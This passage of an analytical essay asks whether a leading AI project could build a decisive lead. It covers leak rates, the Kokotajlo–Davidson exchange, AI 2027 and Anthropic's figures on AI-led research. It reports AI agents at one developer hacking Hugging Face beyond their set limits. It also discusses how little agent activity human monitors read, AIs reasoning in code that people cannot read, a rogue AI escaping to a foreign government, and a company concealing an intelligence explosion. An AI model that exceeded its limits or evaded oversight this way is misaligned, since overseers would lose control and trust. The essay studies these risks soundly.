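If *L* is constant, the lead in time equals the average life of a secret multiplied by the ratio of *a* to the follower's yearly gain. Here that is two years times 10 percent, or 0.2 years. The calculation in the section on papers and job changes put the leader 10 to 15 industrial-era years ahead at ten times the old speed. It assumed that followers learned everything from leaks, so the ratio was 100 percent.

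Kokotajlo's claim that discoveries leak at a human pace still matters after his retraction, because it determines whether a project keeps the same lead in time when progress speeds up. But at ten times the old speed, a lead of 0.2 years equals only two years of progress at the industrial-era rate, and his argument requires thirty.

Kokotajlo repeated the claim in August 2025, in a comment on Forethought's essay about whether one country could outgrow the world. Tom Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention. Davidson was assuming that followers had AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was assuming they were human. In the example, if only the leader's research speeds up tenfold, *a* rises to 910 and the lead settles at about 1.8 years, or 18 industrial-era years.

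*L* also has to include independent rediscovery, which speeds up with the followers' own research. In the earlier example, a follower hears of a discovery after 12 months on average or rediscovers it after 24. A tenfold speed-up of everyone's research raises *L* from 1.5 to 6 in that example, a fourfold increase that falls between the two cases in the table.

The equation simplifies a good deal. It gives every idea the same value and the same chance of leaking, whereas a leader would guard its best ideas most carefully. It assumes that the follower can use an idea as soon as it hears of it, which favours the follower. It also keeps *a* constant, although hoarded ideas should help the leader find more. If each idea in the gap yields *g* further ideas a year, the equation becomes

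*dD/dt = a + (g − L)·D*

and the gap settles only if *L* is greater than *g*. With *g* = 0.4, the lead settles at 100 ideas instead of 20. If *g* exceeds *L*, the lead in ideas grows without limit. The lead in time grows too only if the gap grows faster than the follower's rate of discovery, which is why the second car stays three seconds behind.

A constant leak rate is probably the least realistic assumption, because a spy or a hacker may take everything at once. In a later interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says security experts at major AI laboratories have told him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated the laboratories already and could take anything it really wanted. One such theft could reduce *D* almost to zero. With the original numbers, the leader would then need about 17 months to rebuild half of its lead. This evidence is secondhand, but it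 casts doubt on his premise that a leader can limit spying to a low rate.

Some ideas are also hard to hide because rivals can learn from a visible result, as with o1, that an approach is worth pursuing. To keep *L* low, a leader might have to hide what its systems can do as well as how they work, and it would lose customers by doing so.

### Paying for secrecy

Several early readers of the 2019 essay thought that a project that hoarded its discoveries would run short of money. Most companies sell products that contain their discoveries without publishing the discoveries themselves. They spend the income on research and buy products that contain other companies' private discoveries. A project that sold nothing would have to pay for its chips and electricity another way, and its sponsors' wealth might not grow as fast as the economy. If the economy doubles every year, a sponsor with fixed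 wealth who can afford 10 percent of the world's computing power today can afford about 1.25 percent of it three years later.

In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo listed lost sales, spying, hacking and defections among the factors that might shorten a lead. He weighed these against the advantage a project gets from its hoarded discoveries and the ways big companies slow their competitors, such as lobbying for rules that make it harder to enter the market. He added that a known leader attracts talent and investment, and that more users bring more data. But a secretive project gives up some of these benefits, because few people will know that it leads and it may have few users.

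In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, Wei Dai describes a "search engine" model in which a company pays for AGI research by selling AI services while keeping the technology behind them secret, much as Google sells advertising around a search engine that nobody else can inspect. He thought this model could be sustainable in a soft takeoff, whereas relying on investors' money probably would not be.

This weakens the objection about money, and it resembles what the leading AI companies now do. But the same sales expose the company to distillation unless it withholds its best model. A government could avoid this problem more easily by taxing the whole growing economy to fund a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the economy.

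### Would a thirty-year lead be enough?

The comparison between Germany in 1939 and the world of 1910 leaves out supplies. One reader pointed out that Germany went to war without enough fuel or munitions to finish the war, and that the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied what its tanks needed. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have taken western Europe before its tanks ran out of fuel, or reorganised its economy within a year or two. Neither of them can prove their case, but the objection applies to AI as well, because a project thirty years ahead in software still depends on other people's factories, mines and power stations until it can replace them.

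The same reader also raised the war in Afghanistan, which is a more useful test because it is a real case. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the war against the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989. American forces won nearly every battle, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. Kokotajlo accepted the example but was unsure what it implied for AGI. The war at least suggests that a large lead in weapons doesn't guarantee control of a population. An AI that could do the work of police and administrators might avoid this problem, but its owner would then need a lead in more than weapons.

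One of Kokotajlo's naval examples also supports the other side. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world. Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. A country with the shipyards could join the new race almost from the start. An unexpected new method in AI might likewise make the leader's older secrets less valuable, and followers with enough computing power could then start again nearly level with the leader.

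The thirty-year figure also comes from great powers, which were already a large part of the world. A company that spends a billion dollars a year controls roughly a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double in size about 17 times to match the whole, while a country with an eighth of the world economy would have to double three times. Kokotajlo replied with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and controlled most of it within three years. But Cortés was helped by tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic, and he conquered only one region.

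In his review, Kokotajlo was surprised to learn that Christiano agreed with him that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. Christiano did not extend this to companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company, probably one already taken over by its own AIs, that takes over its government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than by fighting the United States.

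### Coalitions, and ideas that get harder to find

Followers could form a coalition that shares research among its members but withholds it from a secretive leader, which would then lose its supply of public ideas. If the leader in the first leak example got 90 of its 100 ideas a year from outside, being cut off would leave it with 10 a year while the coalition gained 90. The coalition would then close a 20-idea lead in three months.

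But a coalition that makes nearly all the world's discoveries has to share them among many people, and the leader needs only one of them to leak the discoveries. Trade embargoes have the same weakness. A coalition could prevent leaks by putting a few people in charge of everyone's research, but Kokotajlo says a successful coalition is just another project, so one project could still end up with a decisive advantage. Calling the coalition a project seems reasonable if a small committee runs it, but much less so if it includes most of the world and its members can leave.

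A reader of the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked what would happen if ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Kokotajlo believes they do, though he hadn't tried to model the effect and didn't think it strongly contradicted his argument. On the simplest assumptions, the effect helps followers. If every project works through the same ideas in the same order, and each idea takes 1 percent more work than the last, a leader 20 ideas ahead needs 22 percent more work for its next idea than the follower does. That more than cancels a 10 percent advantage in research effort.

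Projects don't all pursue the same discoveries, though. The reader suggested that each capability has its own easy discoveries, so a project that opens up a new capability may progress quickly at first and then slow down. Different projects might then lead in different capabilities at different times. Whether any of them gained a decisive advantage would depend on whether a lead in one capability, such as computer hacking, was enough on its own.

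### What Kokotajlo still held

After the retraction, Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff. He also still thought such leads were fairly common in technology and plausible in AI research.

In November 2019 he asked online, *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead on its nearest competitor?* He hoped for statistics but got anecdotes. People suggested Google's search engine, American stealth aircraft, and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which in the 1970s had networked personal computers with windows on their screens. Xerox spent heavily to give each researcher a computer, but it could not stay ahead once manufacturers mass-produced personal computers. One answer warned that a project far ahead of its competitors is hard to distinguish from one "off on a weird tangent". NASA's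 long lead in sending people to the Moon may have lasted because few others thought the trip worth the money.

Most of the AI leads described in the previous section are a few months long. Kokotajlo requires about that much if progress runs 100 times faster, but three years if it runs ten times faster. A four-month lead would also shrink once the takeoff began. If it consists of 33 ideas and the follower starts gaining 10,000 ideas a year instead of 100, the lead falls to a little over a day. To stay four months ahead, the leader would have to rebuild its lead during the takeoff.

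Kokotajlo was also puzzled that his corrected model conflicted with his reading of history, in which sudden takeovers have happened many times and power has become steadily more concentrated. He thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because leaks would not speed up as much as the technology. But he wasn't sure that this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. By 2021 he was also more interested in points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. These may come well before anyone could conquer the world.

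He offered one way around the problem he had found. A takeoff might last several years and still be uneven, with a single company doing, say, 30 percent of the strategically relevant research. He thought starting with that share would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

The leak equation gives a rough test of this claim. The table shows the resulting lead, converted into industrial-era years, if the leader hoards everything it finds, everyone else publishes, and an idea stays secret for two years on average.

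| Leader's share of all new ideas | Progress 10 times faster, leaks unchanged | Progress 100 times faster, leaks unchanged | Leaks speed up as much as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 years | 20 years | 0.2 years |
| 30 percent | 6 years | 60 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 percent | 20 years | 200 years | 2 years |

A company with 30 percent of the research passes the thirty-year threshold only if progress is more than 50 times faster and discoveries still leak at the human rate, which keeps them secret for two years. At 100 times the old speed, a company that starts with no lead reaches the threshold in about 17 months. If secrets last only one year at that speed, its lead approaches thirty years but never exceeds it. At ten times the old speed, secrets would have to last ten years.

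Kokotajlo may be assuming that the company's share would grow during the takeoff, since he mentions 30 percent only as the starting point. The share could grow if the company's hoarded ideas made its research much faster, or if the company bought up computing power that its rivals needed. Without such growth, his claim holds near the top of his range of speeds but not near the bottom.

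## Whether leaks would reach research that an AGI does for itself

Mansfield's survey, the Michigan study and the hiring contests between AI companies all concern secrets that people know. If an AGI makes the discoveries, there may be no employee who has studied them and could take them to a competitor. Suppose ten thousand copies of an AI run experiments in one company's data centre, and one of them finds a better way to train the next model. That copy doesn't go to conferences or share a flat with a rival's employee, and it can't resign for a better-paid job. The company can record everything it writes and erase its memory afterwards.

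If AI does the research, fewer people may know each secret, so job changes would spread fewer of them. This is the case against the third premise of the argument from leaks, that leaks continue when AI does the research. At the Silicon Valley rate used earlier, there is only a 2 percent chance that all ten people who know a secret stay in their jobs for a year, but a 68 percent chance that a single supervisor does. If nobody knows the secret, job changes can't spread it.

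In a short takeoff, though, perfect secrecy would widen a lead only a little. In the previous section's example, discovery speeds up tenfold and leaks continue at the old rate. The leader starts 20 ideas ahead and gains 100 more a year than the follower, while half of the gap leaks each year. After six months the leader is 60 ideas ahead. With no leaks it would be 70 ahead, because little leaks in six months. After two years the lead is 134 ideas with leaks and 220 without, so secrecy matters much more in a long takeoff.

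### The exchange between Kokotajlo and Davidson

In his 2025 discussion with Tom Davidson, Kokotajlo gave two reasons for expecting leaks to stop mattering. One was his old claim that leaks happen at a human pace. If China were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still take about as long as they do now to buy a new Chinese product, work out how it was made and build their own. By then the product would be hopelessly out of date.

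His other reason was that once AIs do the leader's research, the number of people with important knowledge falls towards zero, and a human spy can't get a job among the AIs. He thought stopping AIs from leaking would be fairly easy compared with stopping a whole industry of people. He was also fairly confident that a project further into its intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack.

Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline. But he doubted that they account for much of the spread of technology, though he allowed that AI might be an exception. He guessed that OpenAI had done more to help its rivals by selling o1 and publishing its results than spies had. He thought AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because imitators can start from a finished product or a public demonstration, which inventors lack.

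Kokotajlo then realised that Davidson was assuming the followers had comparable AI. He accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil all had their own superhuman AI workforces, copying would speed up almost as much as invention.

Suppose human engineers need a year to copy a product, and the leader is advancing at 100 times the ordinary human rate.

| Follower's speed at copying | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress meanwhile, in years at the ordinary rate |
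|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 12 months | 100 |
| 10 times human speed | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 100 times human speed | 4 days | 1 |

In the last row, the follower is no worse off than an imitator is today. It is hard to know which row describes a follower whose AI is some months behind the leader's. Kokotajlo based his answer on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month forecast of a race to superhuman AI. In that forecast, when the leader reaches 100 times the normal pace of algorithmic progress, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. A project three months behind might copy one of the leader's products in a month or two, but he expected the product to be obsolete by then.

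Davidson accepted much of this. He estimated that a six-month gap in such a steep explosion would mean about a millionfold difference in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods). He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. Germany might then be unable to keep up by using Chinese AI that was six months behind.

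Davidson and Kokotajlo agree that followers need comparable AI, and that in a steep enough explosion, AI six months behind would not be comparable. They disagree more about how long this would last. Davidson expects followers to have nearly equal AI once improvements in software begin to run out, and they could still catch up if building new industry takes many more years. Kokotajlo expects software and industry to take off together. Open-weight models are already about four to six months behind, on the estimates given earlier, so their developers would be at risk of falling too far behind if the explosion were as steep as in *AI 2027*. The leading American companies are closer together, and one of them could plausibly have AI good enough to copy another's work.

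### Renting the leader's AI researcher

A follower might not need to build comparable AI if it can buy access to the leader's. For this reason, the economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether self-improvement secures a lead at all. Suppose a company uses one model to train a second, and the second to train a third. If it then sells access to the third, a follower can use it to train a fourth without paying for the research behind the earlier ones.

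The follower wouldn't get ahead this way unless the leader stopped making progress or used its own model badly, because the leader had the third model first. The follower would also need enough computing power to train the fourth model. But the leader's advantage from better AI researchers would shrink to the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Something like this may already happen on a small scale, since Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help with its AI research.

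A developer's obvious defence is to keep its best model inside the company and sell a weaker or narrower one, or only what the best model makes. It could also limit each customer's use, which would work well if serious research requires running huge numbers of copies at once. It could train the model to refuse to help competitors, though a competitor can split a project into harmless-looking programming tasks.

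Whether the leading project would want to stop its AI from helping imitators depends partly on its business. Davidson pointed out that if two leading projects were equally advanced, or many companies resold access to their models, competition might let foreign firms rent AI good enough to copy almost anything. A lone project that also made the final products would have a strong reason to block imitators. But if it only rented out AI and other companies owned the products, it could earn money from both the inventors and the firms copying them. Its government might object to the copying, but the project would have little reason to.

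### How much AI research AI does now

The argument that nobody will know the secrets depends on people having largely left the research. Anthropic published figures on this in September 2026, using a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

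Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that AI did at least large parts of the job under close human direction across more than 90 percent of the work, a figure that includes the 26 percent. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

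These numbers are rough estimates that Anthropic calculated from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to judge work done by AI carries its own risks. The index counts work rather than discoveries, so Claude's 26 percent could be mostly routine programming that a rival would have no use for, or could include some of the company's best ideas. The index also doesn't show how much faster research has become.

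It matters more for secrecy that somebody sets and supervises each of these tasks. That person presumably knows what Claude tried and whether it worked, which may be all a rival wants to know. The figures therefore don't support the idea that AI is already making discoveries that no human knows about. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months does suggest that fewer people may soon know about each result. That would happen if each employee supervised many more projects, but not if Anthropic put several people on each of a larger number of projects.

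Anthropic's monitoring figures show how little of its AI's work people could read in full. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. Mint reports that one automatic system checks every action before it happens, and that another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a person. According to Business Today, the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so at most about one in a million reaches a person this way. Staff presumably read others during their own work, so this doesn't measure how much they understand. But a useful discovery could easily be in a transcript that nobody has opened.

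The monitoring could also help to keep secrets, because a system that checks every action before it happens could block an agent from sending research outside the company. In August the first system blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total, although the accounts don't include a count of those that involved confidential information.

### Would people need to understand the results?

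A company could stop its employees from reading the AI's research, but that would make the research less safe and perhaps lower its quality. Executives could let the AI decide which discoveries deserve a large training run, but most would want to see at least a summary first. If the summary leaked, a sentence such as "we can skip this stage of training if we double that one" might save a competitor months.

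AI could even make some secrets easier to leak, by putting tacit knowledge into words. An AI researcher can write up everything it tries, including the failures, and answer questions about it. An employee may learn more from an evening with those reports than from a month among people doing the same work. The company can restrict the reports, but then its own safety staff can't easily check what the AI is doing.

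People might also lose the ability to follow the research. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's researchers start to fall behind in mid-2027. When they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply with a report showing that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. A researcher could still tell a rival which ideas had failed. A few months later, the AIs think in an internal code that people can't read, and staff can barely follow the research. If that happened, a rival would gain much less by hiring the staff, though they might still know roughly what the newest system could do and how much computing power it had used.

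### Could the AIs themselves leak?

Kokotajlo's claim that AIs are easy to silence deserves more scrutiny than Davidson gave it. If a thousand people each have an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, at least one of them almost certainly will. If a thousand identical copies of an AI share a single 1 percent chance of being the kind of system that leaks, the chance of any leak is only 1 percent. For real copies, the chance would fall between these two, because they work on different tasks and read different things.

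This makes copies safer on average, but failures would be much larger. An outsider who finds a way to trick one copy into revealing secrets can probably trick the others. A fault in training could give every copy the same reason to help an outsider. Officials in *AI 2027* worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign government in return for protection.

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Engadget. That was a break-in rather than a leak of research, but it shows that a leading developer can fail to keep its agents within the limits it sets. Kokotajlo may be right that AIs will keep secrets better than people do, but he has much less reason to be confident that the first AIs able to run a research programme will.

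### What rivals can steal or find for themselves

Stolen weights don't ordinarily reveal the developer's methods, but automating research could change this. In *AI 2027*, the leading company trains its AI partly on the company's own code to make it better at the company's research. A model trained this way would retain some of its developer's methods, and a thief could extract them by prompting it. As AIs take over the research, fewer people might know a company's secrets, but the file containing the model's weights might hold a large share of them.

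The file containing an AGI's weights would be hard to move. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a model of about 10 terabytes, and a company that slows theft by closing most of the fast connections out of its data centres. A thief using the same method as before would then need more than three months to copy the file. Limiting bandwidth would not stop a person from describing a discovery out loud, however. If the company updated the weights every day, a stolen copy would start to fall behind at once, but it would still be as good a researcher as it was on the day of the theft.

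Rivals' AIs could also make the same discoveries independently, perhaps sooner than human rivals would. The leading models have similar designs and have learned from much the same text, so they may tend to suggest similar experiments. Nobody has measured this tendency for important discoveries, and if a leader trained its AI on years of private results, that AI's suggestions would be less like those of other AIs.

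The speed of rediscovery would depend heavily on computing power. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking at about 50 times human speed, speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they have too few chips to test all their ideas. If chips are the main limit, a follower with half as many could rediscover in about four months what took the leader two, provided its AIs were about as good at choosing experiments. If they were much worse at it, they would waste most of their chips and take far longer. Comparable AI is therefore as important for rediscovery as it is for copying.

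### Would one system's discoveries work in another?

A leaked discovery doesn't help a rival if it works only inside the system that made it. Yudkowsky expected this to be true of most improvements an AI makes to itself. In December 2008 he gave the example of two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so even if both run the same code, neither can simply copy the other's ideas. He thought copying would be far harder between AIs with different designs. A programmer writing a chess program could download a database of old games, but not another program's understanding of chess.

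Yudkowsky made an exception for abstract insights, such as a new algorithm for a task that many AIs perform, which sophisticated AIs might sell to each other. But an AI that could understand and install such an algorithm could already do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on one. When a standard design wins, firms compete by making smaller changes to it, which their rivals can reuse. He thought Yudkowsky was generalising from visionaries who like to start from scratch, whereas companies with customers try harder to match standards and share code. In his view, people who start alone rarely beat groups whose members can add to each other's work.

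Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, because he expected accumulated knowledge to matter most, and partly because Cyc was an attempt to build something other researchers could share. He thought it was a fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

Today's models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Developers have settled on the transformer, much as Hanson would have predicted, and a training method from one laboratory usually makes sense at another. Developers also reuse trained parts. They can connect a model that processes images to one that processes language, or average the weights of two models adapted from the same original. On the other hand, the models rely much more on general learning from raw text than on hand-coded knowledge like that in Cyc.

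Yudkowsky was closer on the exchange of learned content. Averaging the weights of two models generally fails if they were trained separately from the start, because each stores its knowledge in a different arrangement. Nobody has an efficient, reliable way to copy a fact directly from one model to another, and developers mostly train new large models from scratch. Distillation avoids the problem by using text, which both models can process whatever their internal design. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, as he thought cheaper computing power would encourage AIs to share data and redo the learning themselves.

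Rivals could probably use an AGI's general discoveries about training, but not its detailed adjustments to its own weights. Other discoveries would depend on the leader's computing power or software. A method that helps only in an enormous training run is useless to a small company, and a fix for the leader's own software may not help anyone else. These limits protect the leader much better against weak followers than against a competitor with a similar cluster and capable engineers.

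AI could also undo the convergence that Hanson predicted. If each leading system redesigned its successor several times in private, the designs might become so different that one company's methods no longer suited another's models. In *AI 2027*, the internal language of the newest AI is as unreadable to its predecessor as the predecessor's is to people. A rival's AI would presumably struggle to read that language too, though it might be able to translate the general ideas.

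### Secret intelligence explosions

A leading developer could try to hide both its discoveries and the speed-up in its research. It might fear that its government would take it over, that the public would demand a halt, or that rivals and foreign spies would redouble their efforts. If it succeeded, rivals would not even know that an approach works. Knowing this helped DeepSeek after o1's release.

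AI staff would make this kind of secrecy much easier. A dictatorship could keep researchers on a secret weapons project from leaving the site for years, and have guards monitor their conversations and question them regularly. But few good researchers would choose to work there, and fear would probably make the staff worse at their jobs. A company could impose equivalent conditions on its AIs with few of these drawbacks. It could move junior human researchers to unrelated projects instead of dismissing them, to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. The few people left on the secret project could use AI assistants that gave each of them only the facts their own task required.

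Money and buildings are harder to hide. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the photographs don't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to do research, and the company would have built most of its centres before the explosion began. An explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, though this is little more than a guess. The Channel Tunnel, which private investors paid for, cost about $21 billion in today's money. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion, but its investors could see a popular product. A secretive company would probably go on selling weaker models, which its investors could also see.

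An employee might still raise the alarm. But AI companies and their staff make so many dramatic claims that outsiders could dismiss a true one, especially after false rumours. The employee would need evidence, such as records of the AI's work or many internal messages. If the intelligence explosion lasted only a few months, it might be over before people agreed on what the evidence meant.

A company the size of today's leaders seems unlikely to keep its research completely secret indefinitely, but it could plausibly do so for a few months. Competitors would be harder to fool than the public, since they could notice that a rival was using far more computing power than its customers needed, or had stopped recruiting researchers. They would then have a reason to hurry, but they would not have learned the rival's methods. Business Today says Anthropic has proposed that every leading developer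 regularly publish figures like its own, which would make a sudden change harder to conceal.

### *AI 2027* as a worked example

The leading company in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals start three to nine months behind. Its main Chinese competitor is DeepCent. The table shows OpenBrain's lead through 2027 and how much its AIs speed up research, as a multiple of the speed of algorithmic progress without AI.

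| Month | OpenBrain's research | What its rivals have |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 makes progress 3 times as fast | Spies among the people who know what Agent-2 can do |
| February | Agent-2 keeps improving | China steals Agent-2's weights |
| March | Agent-3 makes progress 4 times as fast | DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 |
| May | New security rules remove many staff | One spy still passes methods to China |
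| July | OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 | Other American companies approach OpenBrain's January level |
| August | Progress is 25 times as fast | DeepCent's is 10 times as fast, and it is two months behind |
| September | Agent-4 makes progress about 50 times as fast | China has lost its last spy |

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public and tells only 200 of its researchers and 50 officials about the model's full abilities. That group is small for such an important project but still large enough to leak. China has often coerced the spies, for example by threatening their families. After the weights are stolen, OpenBrain protects them much better, but many of its methods are still simple enough to pass on in conversation. Its employees still go to parties in San Francisco and live with people who work for other AI companies.

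These leaks matter well into the explosion. The last spy keeps reporting after AI has taken over all the programming, and gives China the design of Agent-3 and plans for Agent-4. The government catches the spy only when it starts to wiretap OpenBrain's employees, around the time research reaches 25 times its normal speed. Although the story's lead author expects human leaks to dry up, in the story they keep a rival within two months of the leader until quite late.

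The stolen model doesn't bring DeepCent level with OpenBrain, mainly because DeepCent has half the computing power. In August OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary progress every month, and DeepCent makes 10. If both kept to those speeds, DeepCent would fall behind by a further 15 months of ordinary progress each month, which would take it a month and a half to make up. If DeepCent sped up as OpenBrain had, its lag in time would grow more slowly or not at all.

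The scenario may understate leaks between American companies. If researchers changed jobs at the Silicon Valley rate, about six of the 200 would leave in an ordinary month, and a trailing company would pay very large sums to hire one of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss spies at length but say very little about recruitment. They might answer that few researchers would leave a winning project if they believed human work would be useful for only a few more months, and that a government in an arms race could stop those who tried.

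AI 2027 describes much of its forecast as guesswork, and its authors rewrote it many times until they found it plausible. It isn't independent support for Kokotajlo's side of his exchange with Davidson, because he is its lead author and took his estimate of the six-month gap from it. If research sped up less steeply than in the scenario, a developer six months behind would have AI much closer to the leader's, and could copy or rediscover far more of the leader's work.

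## Whether the leading project could take over whole industries

A project with much better AI than anyone else would not automatically take over the economy, because it would still have to turn its AI into things people buy, in industries where other firms already have the factories, staff and customers.

A monopoly, strictly speaking, is a market with a single seller. Market power, which is more common, is a firm's ability to charge more than a competitive price, or let quality slip, without losing most of its customers. A market is winner-take-all if a small advantage tends to bring one firm nearly all the sales.

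Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe two ways for one firm to end up with a market. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than two could. If *C(Q)* is the cost of making *Q* units, this means that

*C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)*

One way a firm can keep an industry to itself is through high fixed costs. If a single factory could make all the ping-pong balls in the world, competition from a second would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball. Neither owner would recover the cost of the building, so other firms have little reason to try. The second way is through network effects, which make a product more useful to each customer as more people use it. Network effects don't always protect a winner for long, and MySpace collapsed quickly once Facebook arrived.

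An AI developer could monopolise AI models, or the goods and services that AI helps to produce. The best-known story about the second kind of monopoly does not mention AI.

### Hanson's UberTool

In the posts that opened the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in November 2008, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists who had received a business plan from a company called UberTool.

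UberTool is a company that makes tools. Some tools help improve one another in a loop, as when faster computers help engineers design the chips for still faster computers. UberTool has found a set of tools with unusually short and strong loops of this kind, and plans to spend millions of dollars improving them, using each improved version to make the next. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own developers more productive. It will continue until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries.

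The potential payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing in UberTool. Hanson wanted to know what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance.

For the plan to work, the tools have to keep improving one another for long enough. Hanson noted that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that only three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. UberTool's developers also have to find the improvements without help from outside users, keep them secret, and pay their bills with hardly any sales. The tools have to be so general that a firm with no experience of banking or shipbuilding can beat the established firms in those industries.

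Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team used its tools to develop better tools, much as UberTool would. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without displacing anybody. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. In his view, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate from a large community of builders and users. UberTool would cut itself off from nearly all of that community. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* likewise claims that, in innovation generally, most small gains come from hands-on builders and users, so a thing tends to improve more when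 more people use it.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his team's tools did little to help it build more. This distinction seems reasonable, since a better mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, while a better AI researcher can do the engineer's work itself. Today's AI companies therefore come closer to UberTool than Engelbart did, with the important difference that they sell most of their tools while they improve them.

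Even a successful UberTool would meet resistance when it entered other markets, for several reasons that Hanson lists among the factors that widen or narrow a lead. Other firms can survive by serving different niches, and buyers may not respond much to a difference in quality. The winner's suppliers share in its gains, and governments can stop one firm from winning too much.

Hanson's 2019 Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* added an argument about the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to emerge in each industry, and the monopolists then to merge. Most scholars now disagree, because a firm usually does better to buy something than to make it, unless it has to coordinate the work closely with its main decisions or would struggle to write a contract with a supplier.

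Hanson quotes critics who think AI could be different because, if many services need similar abilities, one system might provide them all more efficiently than many separate ones. That may well be true, but one system can serve ten thousand separate companies, so a general AI doesn't require a single firm that runs many industries. I think the better objection to Hanson is about management.

Executives lose track of local detail as a firm grows, and an AI that could keep track of it would remove one reason smaller firms often do better. Nobody knows how much larger this would make the most efficient firm.

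### Hall's argument for specialising and trading

In *Singularity, part 3*, a February 2009 Foresight Institute essay, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asks whether a new AI should spend its time improving itself or take a job and buy its improvements. He reaches a conclusion close to Hanson's.

He estimates that about 30,000 people were then doing the research that improved AI, and assumes that together they improved it as fast as Moore's law improved chips, which on his figures is about 60 percent a year. An AI as capable as one person, working full time on its own improvement, would add a thirty-thousandth of that, or 0.002 percent a year. It would improve faster if it worked as an accountant and spent its salary on new hardware, because it would then benefit from everyone's research. This holds even if his estimate of the number of researchers is far too high. If 300 researchers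 were enough to produce the same progress, the AI working alone would still improve by only 0.2 percent a year.

Waiting until it could design its own chips would not help the AI. Intel would be hiring AIs too, so the standard the AI had to beat would rise as fast as its own ability. Hall concludes that an AI that worked alone to improve itself would fall steadily further behind the general market.

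The weak point in Hall's argument is the assumption that the AI can do only as much work as one person. Hall also considers a case in which 30,000 copies of an AI replace all 30,000 researchers, and calculates that a decade later the copies would be doing the work of about 5 billion people. He treats the copies as a scientific community, but if one company owned them all, it would start with as much research capacity as the rest of the field had before. It would then no longer be clearly better off buying improvements from outsiders than making its own. Hall's argument is therefore much stronger as a case against a takeover by a lone AI in a basement than against one by a company with a large data centre.

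Some of his supporting evidence also no longer holds. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Two years later he argued that if programming were easy to automate, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. Programming has since become one of the main uses of AI. *Codex app bypasses Cursor, VS Code on Mac* reports that more than a million developers used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, in a single month around the start of 2026. But Hall was right that advances in programming quickly become tools for human programmers. OpenAI uses Codex itself and also sells it to programmers at other firms.

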